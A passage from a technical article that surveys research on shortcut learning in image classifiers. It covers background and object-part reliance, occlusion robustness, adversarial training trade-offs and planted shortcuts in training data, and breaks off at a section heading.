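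In a small test, four models answered 50 questions about whether a particular object was in a picture. They then answered 50 more questions about the same pictures, on objects that were present but unexpected, or absent but expected. On the F1 measure, where guessing scores about 50 and perfect answers score 100, GPT-5 fell from 100 to 60.8, and the other three models fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58.

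Li, Ling and colleagues attribute the fall purely to the mismatch between object and scene, because the pictures stayed the same. But the objects in the questions changed, and some may have been harder to see or easier to confuse. For example, one question asked about a sheep in a picture of a cow. Their larger benchmark of 2,000 questions has a similar weakness, because its questions about unexpected objects cover only the smaller objects in each picture. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on this benchmark. It answered "yes" to 42% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for 50%, so it wrongly answered "no" about 160 more times than it wrongly answered "yes".

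GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and stronger models have replaced it. Newer tests still find the problem, although they measure it less directly. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) introduces ContraSense, a set of pictures and texts that deliberately violate common expectations about backgrounds and other things, and concludes that current models still struggle with them. *LeVLJEPA* (July 2026) applies ImageNet-9 to vision-language encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for such models. A simple classifier using the best encoder scored 97.0% on unedited pictures, 91.0% with another background from the same class and 79.8% with a background that could come from any class. The 11.3-point drop between the last two scores is not much smaller than the 13 points that the best networks trained on the nine classes lost in 2020.

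### Is the background legitimate evidence?

One reply to these results is that a good classifier should use the background. Seijdel and colleagues tested networks and 40 people, who saw each picture for about a thirtieth of a second. The people, like the networks, made fewer errors when the background matched the object. Xiao and colleagues say that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

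The reply is strongest for small objects, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. In the earlier figures for ordinary photographs, the sea appears in 95% of the pictures with ships and 5% of those without, so visible sea multiplies the odds of a ship by 19, and its absence divides them by 19.

| Ship | Odds from the object alone | Odds at sea | Odds in dry dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and clear | 1,000 to 1 | 19,000 to 1 | 53 to 1 |
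| Small and blurred | 5 to 1 | 95 to 1 | about 1 to 4 |

The best possible classifier for these pictures would recognise the large ship anywhere but miss the small one in dry dock, so some of the loss on small objects in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet may reflect a sensible use of weak evidence. This explanation is less convincing when the object is easy to see. An object that fills a quarter of the picture should usually outweigh its background, yet ConvNeXt-Base still lost 12 to 16 points of accuracy at that size.

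The false alarms on empty bird feeders may also be defensible, because ImageNet has no class for feeders and "hummingbird" may be the best label available. But the networks also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", apparently based on the background, even though the bees were in plain view and "bee" is an ImageNet class.

The reply also fails when the background changes, as when biologists train a classifier at a few camera-trap sites and then use it at many others.

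### Do larger models rely on the background less?

Older experiments suggested that deeper and more accurate networks are less easily misled by backgrounds. Seijdel and colleagues compared networks of the same family with 6 to 152 layers and found that the deeper ones lost less accuracy on mismatched backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone but also less easily misled by them. The weakest of their ImageNet-trained networks lost 13.6 percentage points of accuracy when the background no longer matched the object, and the strongest lost 7.8.

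Results for newer models are less encouraging. Three of the CLIP models allow a fairly clean comparison because they differ in size but share the same training data, patch size and resolution. The percentages below are again background-driven errors as a share of all pictures.

| Model, from smallest to largest | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, object rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 6.8% | 24.8% |
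| ViT-H | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 6.8% | 21.7% |

Increasing model size made no difference for objects of ordinary size and helped only slightly for rescaled ones. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend smaller patches, to capture finer detail. Their results support this for small objects, but for objects of ordinary size, OpenAI's model with smaller patches had a slightly higher share of background-driven errors than its counterpart with larger patches.

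A network that is more accurate on unedited pictures can be less accurate on edited ones. A network called Hiera scored 84.5% on unedited pictures, and a ResNet-50 scored 80.2%. When Fatima and colleagues put a small object in the centre of a random background, Hiera scored 4.6% and the ResNet-50 scored 11.8%.

Training data seem to matter more than network size. Neuhaus and colleagues measured, for example, how reliably a network gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a real hummingbird than to an empty feeder, and averaged the scores over 100 such features. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of two ConvNeXt networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, the smaller scored 0.802 and the larger 0.803. Versions first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 classes, scored 0.892 and 0.910.

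A likely reason is that the larger collection has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. Even so, the larger of these networks labelled most of the handwriting "quill". It still scored 0.93 for that class because real quills usually received an even higher probability than the handwriting.

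## How much does over-reliance on one object part damage accuracy?

Estimates of the accuracy lost to over-reliance on one object part are less firm than those for backgrounds. Few experiments hide a single named part, and most of those used older networks. Newer experiments usually hide part of the object without controlling which part.

Over-reliance on the ear made the horse classifier in the worked example miss a horse in a hood and accept a headband with toy ears. Which kind of error does more damage depends on the pictures. In the earlier invented figures, an ear is visible in 90% of ordinary horse pictures and 10% of other pictures. If half of all pictures show horses, a classifier that looks only at the ear is right 90% of the time. In the stable, where hoods cover half of the horses' ears, its accuracy falls to 70%, and all the new errors are missed horses. If the horses wear no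 hoods but zebras raise the share of other pictures with a similar ear to 60%, accuracy falls to 65%, and all the new errors are false alarms.

### Hiding one named part

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016). They took photographs in which annotators had outlined 105 parts of objects from 16 classes, blacked out one part at a time, and measured how far the score for the correct class fell in AlexNet, a 2012 network design.

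Only the wheel mattered much for bicycles. The head mattered most for cats, and the wing was important for birds. For horses, the torso mattered and, to some extent, so did the legs, but very few of the network's most influential features responded to the head. Over-emphasis on a horse's ear is therefore hypothetical, at least for this network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the network favours parts that are visible in most training pictures. Their photographs usually showed whole horses but often showed cats and dogs in close-up.

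This experiment isolates named parts, but it doesn't establish that the classifier gave any of them too much weight. Larger parts mattered more, with a correlation of 0.87 between a part's size and its effect, so the torso may matter mainly because it makes up most of the horse. The researchers also reported changes in score, not accuracy, and a lower horse score doesn't reduce accuracy if "horse" still scores highest.

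In a related test, they switched off individual features in the last convolutional layer. On average, only 9 of the 256 features clearly affected any one class. Switching off these influential features lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8. About 40% of the influential features responded to a part that people could name. The network relied on few features for each class, but usually on more than one part.

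Two papers tested how well networks could identify a bird's species from a single part. In *Real Time Fine-Grained Categorization with Accuracy and Interpretability* (2016), the throat alone gave 68.7% accuracy and the tail 20.0%, compared with 81.56% for an ordinary network. The beak alone gave 63.7% in that paper but only 10% in *Part-Stacked CNN for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2015), so a part's usefulness depends heavily on the network. These results show that one part can be nearly enough to identify a species, but they don't show that an ordinary classifier relies on that part.

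Computer-generated pictures allow a cleaner test. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50 imaginary bird species, whose beaks or tails can be removed without leaving a black patch. Its training set also includes birds with missing parts, so that such pictures are familiar to the network when it is tested. This makes the test fairer, but it also trains the network to classify birds with any one part missing, so the results can't show how much accuracy an ordinarily trained network would lose.

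### Hiding part of the object at random

If a classifier depends on one part, its accuracy should fall when something covers that part. But covering an object also removes information useful to any classifier, and the covering may look like evidence for another class.

Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, tried to solve the problem with a compositional model, which represents an object as a spatial arrangement of parts. It works as follows:

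1. A standard network, VGG-16, turns the picture into a grid of features.
2. The model matches these features to a dictionary of patterns that recur in the training pictures. Many of the patterns resemble parts, such as wheels.
3. For each class, the model has learned where each pattern usually appears, with separate versions for different viewpoints.
4. At each position, it compares two explanations of what it finds there, either the object or unrelated clutter, and uses the one that fits better.
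5. If VGG-16 gives its own answer a probability above 0.6, that answer stands. Otherwise the compositional model decides.

The fourth step keeps a hidden part from counting heavily against the right answer. Suppose leaves cover a car's wheel, and the features at that position have a probability of 0.01 if the car is visible there and 0.2 if the position shows clutter (invented numbers). Without the clutter explanation, the model would multiply the car's likelihood by 0.01. With it, the model assumes in advance a 70% chance that the position shows the object, compares 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 with 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and chooses clutter. The clutter figure is the same for every class, so the leaves can no longer rule out "car" on their own.

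The researchers trained both models on unobstructed pictures and tested them on PASCAL3D+ photographs of six kinds of vehicle. The table shows the models' accuracy when the researchers pasted other objects over the vehicles.

| Share of the vehicle covered | VGG-16 | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 20–40% | 87.9% | 94.4% |
| 40–60% | 66.3% | 91.4% |
| 60–80% | 42.7% | 87.2% |

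The combined model averaged 89.5% accuracy across all levels and types of covering, compared with 75.6% for VGG-16 and 99.5% for people.

Much of VGG-16's loss of accuracy came from what covered the vehicle. It scored 89.2% when white boxes covered 40–60% of the vehicle, 23 points more than when pasted objects did. Representing objects by their parts was not enough to fix this. A compositional model with no way to account for clutter averaged 77.3%, barely better than VGG-16, while a version that accounted for clutter and several viewpoints reached 87.1% without using VGG-16's predictions.

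In a further test, researchers trained VGG-16 on pictures of handwritten digits, some with the right half partly covered. It scored about 97% on new digits partly covered on the right, but only 72% to 76% on those partly covered on the left. A network can therefore learn to classify an object without some of its parts and still depend on others.

These results are now old. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared newer networks with people on 23 classes, using video frames in which real objects hid one another. They trained the networks only on unobstructed objects.

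| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin, the best transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

CompositionalNet, a later model from Kortylewski's group, came last. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that its earlier success depended on simpler scenes and fewer classes.

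When more than half of the object was hidden, people lost 14.7 points of accuracy and Swin, the best network, lost 16.8. If people's loss is a fair estimate of what is unavoidable, only about 2 points of Swin's loss were avoidable, and over-reliance on one part is just one possible cause of them. With 184 pictures at each level, a gap that small could be chance. One part could also be crucial for a few classes without this showing in the average. Networks did considerably worse than people when a fence or leaves partly covered the object.

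### Newer occlusion tests

Objects that cover part of the target still distract newer networks. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) tested DINOv2, a large vision transformer, on 196 types of car. Covering the cars with vegetation or rubble lowered accuracy more than covering them with plain grey masks. Saliency maps stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car under grey masks but often moved to the vegetation or rubble. If accuracy falls when a bush hides part of a car, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier needed the hidden part.

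The shape of the covering also affects how much accuracy falls. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with grey masks in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. One of the better models lost 21.6 points of accuracy when six vertical bars covered about 80% of the picture, but 60.2 points when thin streaks of artificial rain covered the same share.

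The results are more consistent with a classifier that can use any of several parts, but needs to see the fine detail of at least one, than with a classifier that relies on a single part. We would expect a single-part classifier to lose more accuracy to wide bars, which can hide a whole turret or wheel, than to rain, which leaves some of every part visible. However, the masks covered a share of the picture, not of the vehicle, so some bars may have hidden only background.

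Some occlusion tests for models that answer questions about pictures measure a different ability from recognising partly hidden objects. *CAPTURe* (2025) tests whether these models can count objects arranged in a regular pattern when part of the pattern is hidden. Models generally struggle with this, but a model that fails to infer how many cups are behind a box could still recognise a half-hidden cup.

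### Cutting up every part at once

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one type of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape (the shape of individual parts). They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures into 16 categories.

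The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a coarse-grid tile is about 75 pixels across, large enough to contain a horse's head. A fine-grid tile is about 37 pixels across and would often cut through the head. The ResNet-50 with basic training could thus handle misplaced parts but usually failed when the parts themselves were cut up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. They dispute the common view that these networks are inherently biased towards texture. That view rests largely on pictures like the cat with an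 elephant's skin, and they argue that such pictures spread the misleading texture over the background as well and that the texture also contains pieces of local shape.

These results are consistent with over-reliance on parts but can't separate it from other causes, because the shuffle damages every part at once. A network that used ten parts equally could fail just as badly as one that used only the ear. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, and some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared the newer networks for the test. But the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the gap between 28% and 62% must come from how they were trained.

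### When 5% of the pixels are enough

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched images for sufficient input subsets. They use this term for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold, such as 99%, when all the other pixels are replaced with an average value.

The method searches for a set of pixels that is enough on its own to keep the network's confidence at or above a threshold. It tries masking each pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose loss lowers confidence the least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. It then restores pixels, starting with the last one it masked, until confidence reaches the threshold again. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels would take more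 than a billion, so for ImageNet the researchers used gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

The same search can be applied to the earlier horse classifiers by removing whole parts instead of pixels and counting a subset as sufficient if its score is positive. The classifier that gives the ear a weight of 3 still scores +0.5 when only the ear remains, so the ear alone is sufficient. The classifier that weights all five parts equally has a positive score only when at least three parts remain. A small sufficient subset can therefore be a sign of over-emphasis.

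On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on full pictures scored 95.2% on full pictures and 94.8% when given only the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest. New networks trained and tested only on such pixels reached 95.0%, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on a random 5%. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels scored 71.4%, while a network that used full pictures scored 77.5%.

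Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in image regions that mean nothing to people. They stress that these subsets of pixels are not recognisable parts. Four people who saw subsets containing 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class only 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, the pixels often lay outside the object. In a pizza image, these pixels traced the plate and the table, and in a giant panda image they included bamboo.

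The subsets were also of little use to other networks. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same full pictures from a different random start, scored 25.8% on the subsets that the first had classified with 94.8% accuracy. A real part, such as an ear, should be useful to both. The difference between the two networks resembles the multi-view theory, in which each network learns only some of the sufficient features, but here the features seem to be statistical traces in the pixels instead of parts.

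The high accuracy of the newly trained networks should also be interpreted cautiously. The original network saw the whole picture and ranked the pixels by how well they supported its own answer, so the choice of pixels may itself have revealed the class. A picture may also contain several subsets of pixels that are each enough to identify the class, in which case hiding one would not reduce accuracy. The experiment therefore does not estimate how much accuracy is lost when a named part is hidden.

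### Confusing objects that share a part

There is less evidence about the opposite error, in which a classifier mistakes one object for another because they share a part. Relying on one part reduces accuracy most when many classes share that part, and *FunnyBirds* shows how large the loss could be in principle. Each of its 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, but there are only nine different tails. A classifier that looked only at the tail could therefore recognise at most nine species, and its accuracy would be no higher than 18% if all species were equally common.

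Real networks reuse part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found features that responded to wheels or legs in several classes, and one that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. However, the features that most influenced a class were mostly specific to that class, which should limit the confusion. Mohammad and Younis came closer to a direct test by exchanging ship hulls. Their results suggest that, at least for ships, a shared part is more likely to confuse the classifier than to determine its answer.

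Vision-language models can apply a name more broadly than people do. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed models an object with an invented name, then a version altered in ways such as removing parts, adding parts or deforming the object, and asked how far they agreed that both could have that name. Models accepted altered objects that people rejected, although both models and people were more sensitive to changes in shape than in texture. This is consistent with the idea that a few familiar features are enough for a model to apply a name. But the test used names that were new to the models, and it does not show that any one part was responsible. The models tested, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also no longer current.

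### People recognise animals from parts too

One objection is that recognising an animal from a part is a skill rather than a fault. Tür and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects from very small patches. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a person might identify a flamingo by its curved beak and pink wings.

The objection is sound, but it only covers what a classifier does when the part is visible. People can also recognise an object without it. They kept 76% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues cut up the parts, while the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28%. The CLIP transformer matched people on that test, and Swin came close to them on half-hidden objects, so the criticism applies much more to older networks than to the best recent ones.

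The objection does not justify the behaviour of the classifiers that Carter and colleagues studied, either. A person who recognises a flamingo by its beak can point to the beak, and other people will see it too. But neither the human volunteers nor a second copy of the same network could reliably classify images from the 5% subsets.

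## Do shortcuts make a classifier easier to attack?

A shortcut feature makes a classifier easier to attack if the attacker can add, remove or disguise that feature. If the attacker can't, relying on it may make the classifier harder to attack. Szandała and Maciejewski fooled a network with a picture of a deer's head on a spider's web, although it had recognised both in separate pictures. They describe this as a successful adversarial attack. It exploited the background and anyone could see the change, whereas most research on adversarial attacks concerns changes too faint to notice.

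### Why concentrated evidence helps an attacker

Two horse classifiers from the earlier worked example, one with a heavy ear weight and one with equal weights, show when concentrating weight on one part affects how easy a classifier is to attack. Both give a whole horse a score of +2.5, which an attacker must reduce to zero. Researchers measure the size of an attacker's change in several ways, and the table gives the smallest successful change under each.

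| Measure of the change | Ear 3, others 0.5 | All five 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: sum of the changes to all features | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| ℓ2: square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| ℓ∞: largest change to any one feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under an ℓ1 limit, the best attack on the first classifier changes only the ear and needs a third as much change as the best attack on the second. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature at once, so only the sum of the weights matters, and that is 5 for both classifiers. Concentrated evidence therefore helps an attacker only when the limit forces them to choose where to make changes. The same arithmetic applies to a ship classifier that puts most of its weight on the sea.

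Real attackers change features indirectly, by changing pixels, so a heavily weighted feature is a weak point only if the pixel changes they can make have much effect on it.

### Why adversarial training can favour the background

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can make a network rely more on spurious features.

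They began with a linear model that predicts a number. The core features determine the number, and the spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. If ε is the limit on the attacker's change and σ² is the average squared error without an attack, they proved that the average squared error under attack is

0.36 × σ² + (0.80 × σ + ε × size of the weights)²

Ignoring signs, the size of the weights is the largest weight for an ℓ1 attacker, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an ℓ2 attacker, and the sum of the weights for an ℓ∞ attacker. Adversarial training therefore produces smaller weights but somewhat more ordinary error, and spurious features can help shrink the weights.

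Suppose a model must give pictures of ships at sea a score of 1, and the hull and sea features both have the value 1 in those pictures. The table compares a model that uses only the hull with two that get half of the score from the sea. In the last column, the sea feature has the value 3 instead, so it needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same half.

| Attacker's limit | Hull 1, sea 0 | Hull 0.5, sea 0.5 | Hull 0.5, sea 0.17 (larger scale) |
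|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

If a classifier uses the sea as well as the hull, an attacker with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit must spread a limited total change over more features. With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change the sea feature without changing the hull feature any less. Sharing the weight between them then helps only if the sea feature has a larger scale, because the same change matters less.

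Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern when they calculated the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. As they raised ε, the model relied more on the spurious features under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, but under an ℓ∞ limit it did so only when those features had a larger scale. They then broke the correlation between the core and spurious features, and this shift consistently harmed models that used all the features more than models that used only the core ones. The conditions on attack type and scale come from these calculated examples, because the theorem only gives the formula for the error.

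### The trade-off in real networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs by comparing ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with twenty versions adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were trained against ℓ2 perturbations and ten against ℓ∞ perturbations, with five size limits for each combination of architecture and perturbation type.

On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when backgrounds from the same class were replaced with backgrounds from a random class, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations did. A ResNet-50 trained against large ℓ2 perturbations lost 18.9% of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds when the backgrounds were swapped this way, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

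On Waterbirds, the networks' features were kept fixed and only a new last layer was trained. When the background suggested the wrong type of bird, accuracy fell more than in the ordinary network for all ten networks adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations and for six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore fairly strong for ℓ2 perturbations and weak for ℓ∞ perturbations.

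Tests with random noise gave a similar result. Training against stronger ℓ2 perturbations made networks less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise elsewhere. Stronger ℓ∞ training had the same effect in a test with ten broad classes, but not with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale condition explains the difference. Ten broad classes have very different backgrounds, so it takes a large change to make one class's background look like another's. With 1,000 classes, a smaller change may be enough.

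Lower accuracy could explain part of the trade-off. Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures, and Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks tend to lose more accuracy when the background changes. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under new conditions by its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. With noisy or blurred pictures, which keep the usual backgrounds, the ratio was about the same for all the networks. With ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. This supports their explanation, but the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint also differ in ObjectNet, so the background may not account for the whole difference.

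### When a spurious feature protects

The same researchers also showed that a spurious feature can make a network more robust to attack. They gave most pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and most pictures in the other five a slight green tint, then trained ResNet-18 networks on the result. When the tint matched the class as often in the test pictures as in the training pictures, networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked pictures.

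This complicates the suggestion by Geirhos and colleagues that adversarial errors partly result from shortcut learning, because some shortcuts may cause such errors while others prevent them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some add or remove features that predict the class but are easy to disturb, while others, called "adversarial bugs", do neither. Removing a fragile shortcut might stop some attacks of the first kind, but there is no obvious reason for it to stop the bugs.

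Adversarial perturbations can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They trained it on artificial data, used it to perturb those data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the class.

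ℓ∞ perturbations often improved the second classifier when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they helped if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one, and did harm if it was the other way round. Standard adversarial training, which creates new perturbations at every step, gave similar results. For a ship classifier, the outcome would therefore depend on whether the hull or the sea separates ships more clearly from other things. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to measure in real pictures.

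In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a variant of adversarial training that also uses images altered to make the network more confident in the correct class. These alterations moved the network's saliency from the object to the background. Removing the background completely was a poor solution because it considerably lowered accuracy for many ImageNet classes, though others lost little or even gained.

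They therefore varied how much of the background's contribution they subtracted, depending on whether the background seemed to help or mislead the network. On ImageNet, accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks was 42.85%, against 41.70% for an earlier method that always subtracted the full contribution. The gain is small, and their test for a helpful background is doubtful. It counts the background as misleading only if removing the object raises confidence in the correct class. If a classifier gave "ship" a probability of 0.99 for the whole picture and 0.95 for the sea alone, the test would count the sea as helpful.

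### A few decisive pixels

These experiments all concern backgrounds or other spurious features. The closest evidence on object parts comes from studies of how evenly a network relies on different pixels. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats* that a few features dominate the predictions of networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. These networks fail easily when noise or a mask disturbs those features.

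Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly pixels influence a classifier's score. The coefficient is 0 when every pixel has the same influence and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. On 100 ImageNet classes, it was 0.544 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.933 for an adversarially trained one. The effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the total influence of all the pixels, which was 98% smaller in the adversarially trained network. This helps explain why that network withstands faint changes across the whole picture.

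Training the network to match the relative influence of each pixel in an ordinary network made the influence more even. This lowered the Gini coefficient to as little as 0.694 and left the total influence almost unchanged. When masks covered the most influential regions, the error rate fell from about 40.8% to 24.2%. Accuracy under adversarial attack fell by about 2 points at most.

The horse classifiers show why spreading weight evenly across parts helps against noise. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each part, the score's standard deviation is 3.16 when the ear has most of the weight and 2.24 when the weights are equal.

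However, the concentration of influence is not the only factor. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network had more concentrated influence than the ordinary one but withstood masks better. Spreading influence evenly among pixels also doesn't guarantee that it is spread evenly among object parts. In the improved ImageNet networks, the influential pixels still clustered in a few regions, such as a bird's wings. None of these experiments attacked a named part, so whether an over-emphasised ear makes a horse classifier easier to attack remains untested.

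### Frequency shortcuts

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* reports that classes with strong shortcuts can be more robust to attack than others. For each ImageNet class, the researchers searched for a small set of spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns) from which a network could still recognise the class. The search kept 60% of the remaining frequencies at each of six stages, leaving about 5% of the original set.

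They said that a class had a frequency shortcut if the network recognised more than a chosen share of its pictures from these frequencies alone. For "window screen", an extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the filtered pictures but only 66% of the unedited ones, so the other frequencies lowered its accuracy overall.

The researchers then compared classes with and without shortcuts in four networks:

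- Under a one-step ℓ∞ attack, classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy, especially those with strong shortcuts.
- On cartoons, paintings and other artistic renditions, they had lower accuracy.
- On hand-drawn sketches, the two groups had about the same accuracy.

Most of the shortcuts correspond to textures. The researchers explain that adversarial perturbations hardly change a picture's textures, while a drawing may lack them or have different ones. A network could use skin texture to recognise a dugong in an adversarially perturbed photograph, but fail to recognise a drawing of one.

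The classes with shortcuts were also easier to recognise in unedited photographs, which may explain part of their advantage under attack. The test used a one-step attack, which is weaker than attacks that refine a perturbation over many steps. The result therefore doesn't establish that shortcuts protect against stronger attacks.

The frequency study's result is nevertheless compatible with the trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues found. A feature that small perturbations barely affect is useful under attack as long as it still matches the class, which is why adversarial training can increase reliance on it. The feature does harm when it no longer matches the class, as when a ship is in dry dock or a dugong appears in a drawing. Moayeri and colleagues examined how adversarial training changes a network's reliance on backgrounds, while the frequency study compared classes within already trained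 networks. Textures can belong to the object or to its surroundings, so the frequency results are not specific to backgrounds or object parts.

### Planted shortcuts in training data

An attacker can also alter the training pictures. Researchers have developed methods of doing this to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission. The altered pictures look normal, but a network trained on them does badly on unaltered ones.

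Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the faint patterns added by four existing methods were very easy to separate by class. A linear model could identify the class of more than 90% of the training pictures from the patterns alone, compared with about 50% from the original pictures. The researchers then made their own simple patterns. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with these patterns scored 13.5% on clean test pictures, compared with 94.7% for one trained on clean pictures and 10% for guessing. On 100 ImageNet classes, the patterns reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%.

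A minority of clean pictures greatly reduced the damage. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures had a pattern, accuracy was 86.3%, almost the same as the 86.5% from training on the clean 20% alone. The network learned almost nothing useful from the altered pictures, but they didn't stop it from learning from the clean ones. This fits the earlier finding that a few exceptions to a shortcut can strongly influence training.

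The planted feature can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) set the pixel at one position to the same colour in every training picture of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures had 15.56% accuracy on clean ones. When the researchers moved the altered pixels to other pictures at random, the network chose the class the pixel had marked in training 72.43% of the time.

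Adversarial training undid much of the damage from an existing method that spreads faint changes over the whole picture, bringing accuracy to 83.02%. When the training pictures also had the altered pixel, accuracy was only 10.61%. The scale condition suggests that this is because adversarial training usually allows only a small change to each pixel, which isn't enough to disguise one with an extreme colour, so the network can continue to rely on it.

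A network with low accuracy may still have learned something about the object. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) froze networks at different points in their training on altered pictures, then trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean ones. An untrained network with random weights, given a new last layer in the same way, reached 36.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For six of the eleven kinds of alteration, the best result was at least 10 points higher, with a maximum of 70.0%. The best result was 47.7% for the one-pixel method and 43.3% for the patterns made by Yu and colleagues. Networks trained on planted shortcuts can therefore learn some useful features without using them, but they learn much less about the objects than networks trained on clean pictures.

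The same study found that a planted pattern can be effective even if a linear model can't separate it easily. One effective kind was harder for a linear model to separate than the original pictures.

Planted patterns differ from backgrounds and object parts because they cover the whole picture or sit in a fixed position regardless of what it shows. They are also more reliable than most natural shortcuts, since every training picture of a class had its pattern in the main experiments, whereas some photographs of ships do not show the sea. The results are strong evidence of simplicity bias, but a classifier would probably ignore less of the object if the shortcut were a natural background or an ear.

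## Which training methods reduce reliance on backgrounds?

A small share of clean pictures can undo much of the damage from a planted shortcut. Most methods for reducing reliance on backgrounds use this effect by giving more influence to the few training pictures whose background does not match the class, or by creating more such pictures. Several of these methods work well for backgrounds, but fewer could help with an over-emphasised part, such as a horse's ear.

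### The Waterbirds benchmark

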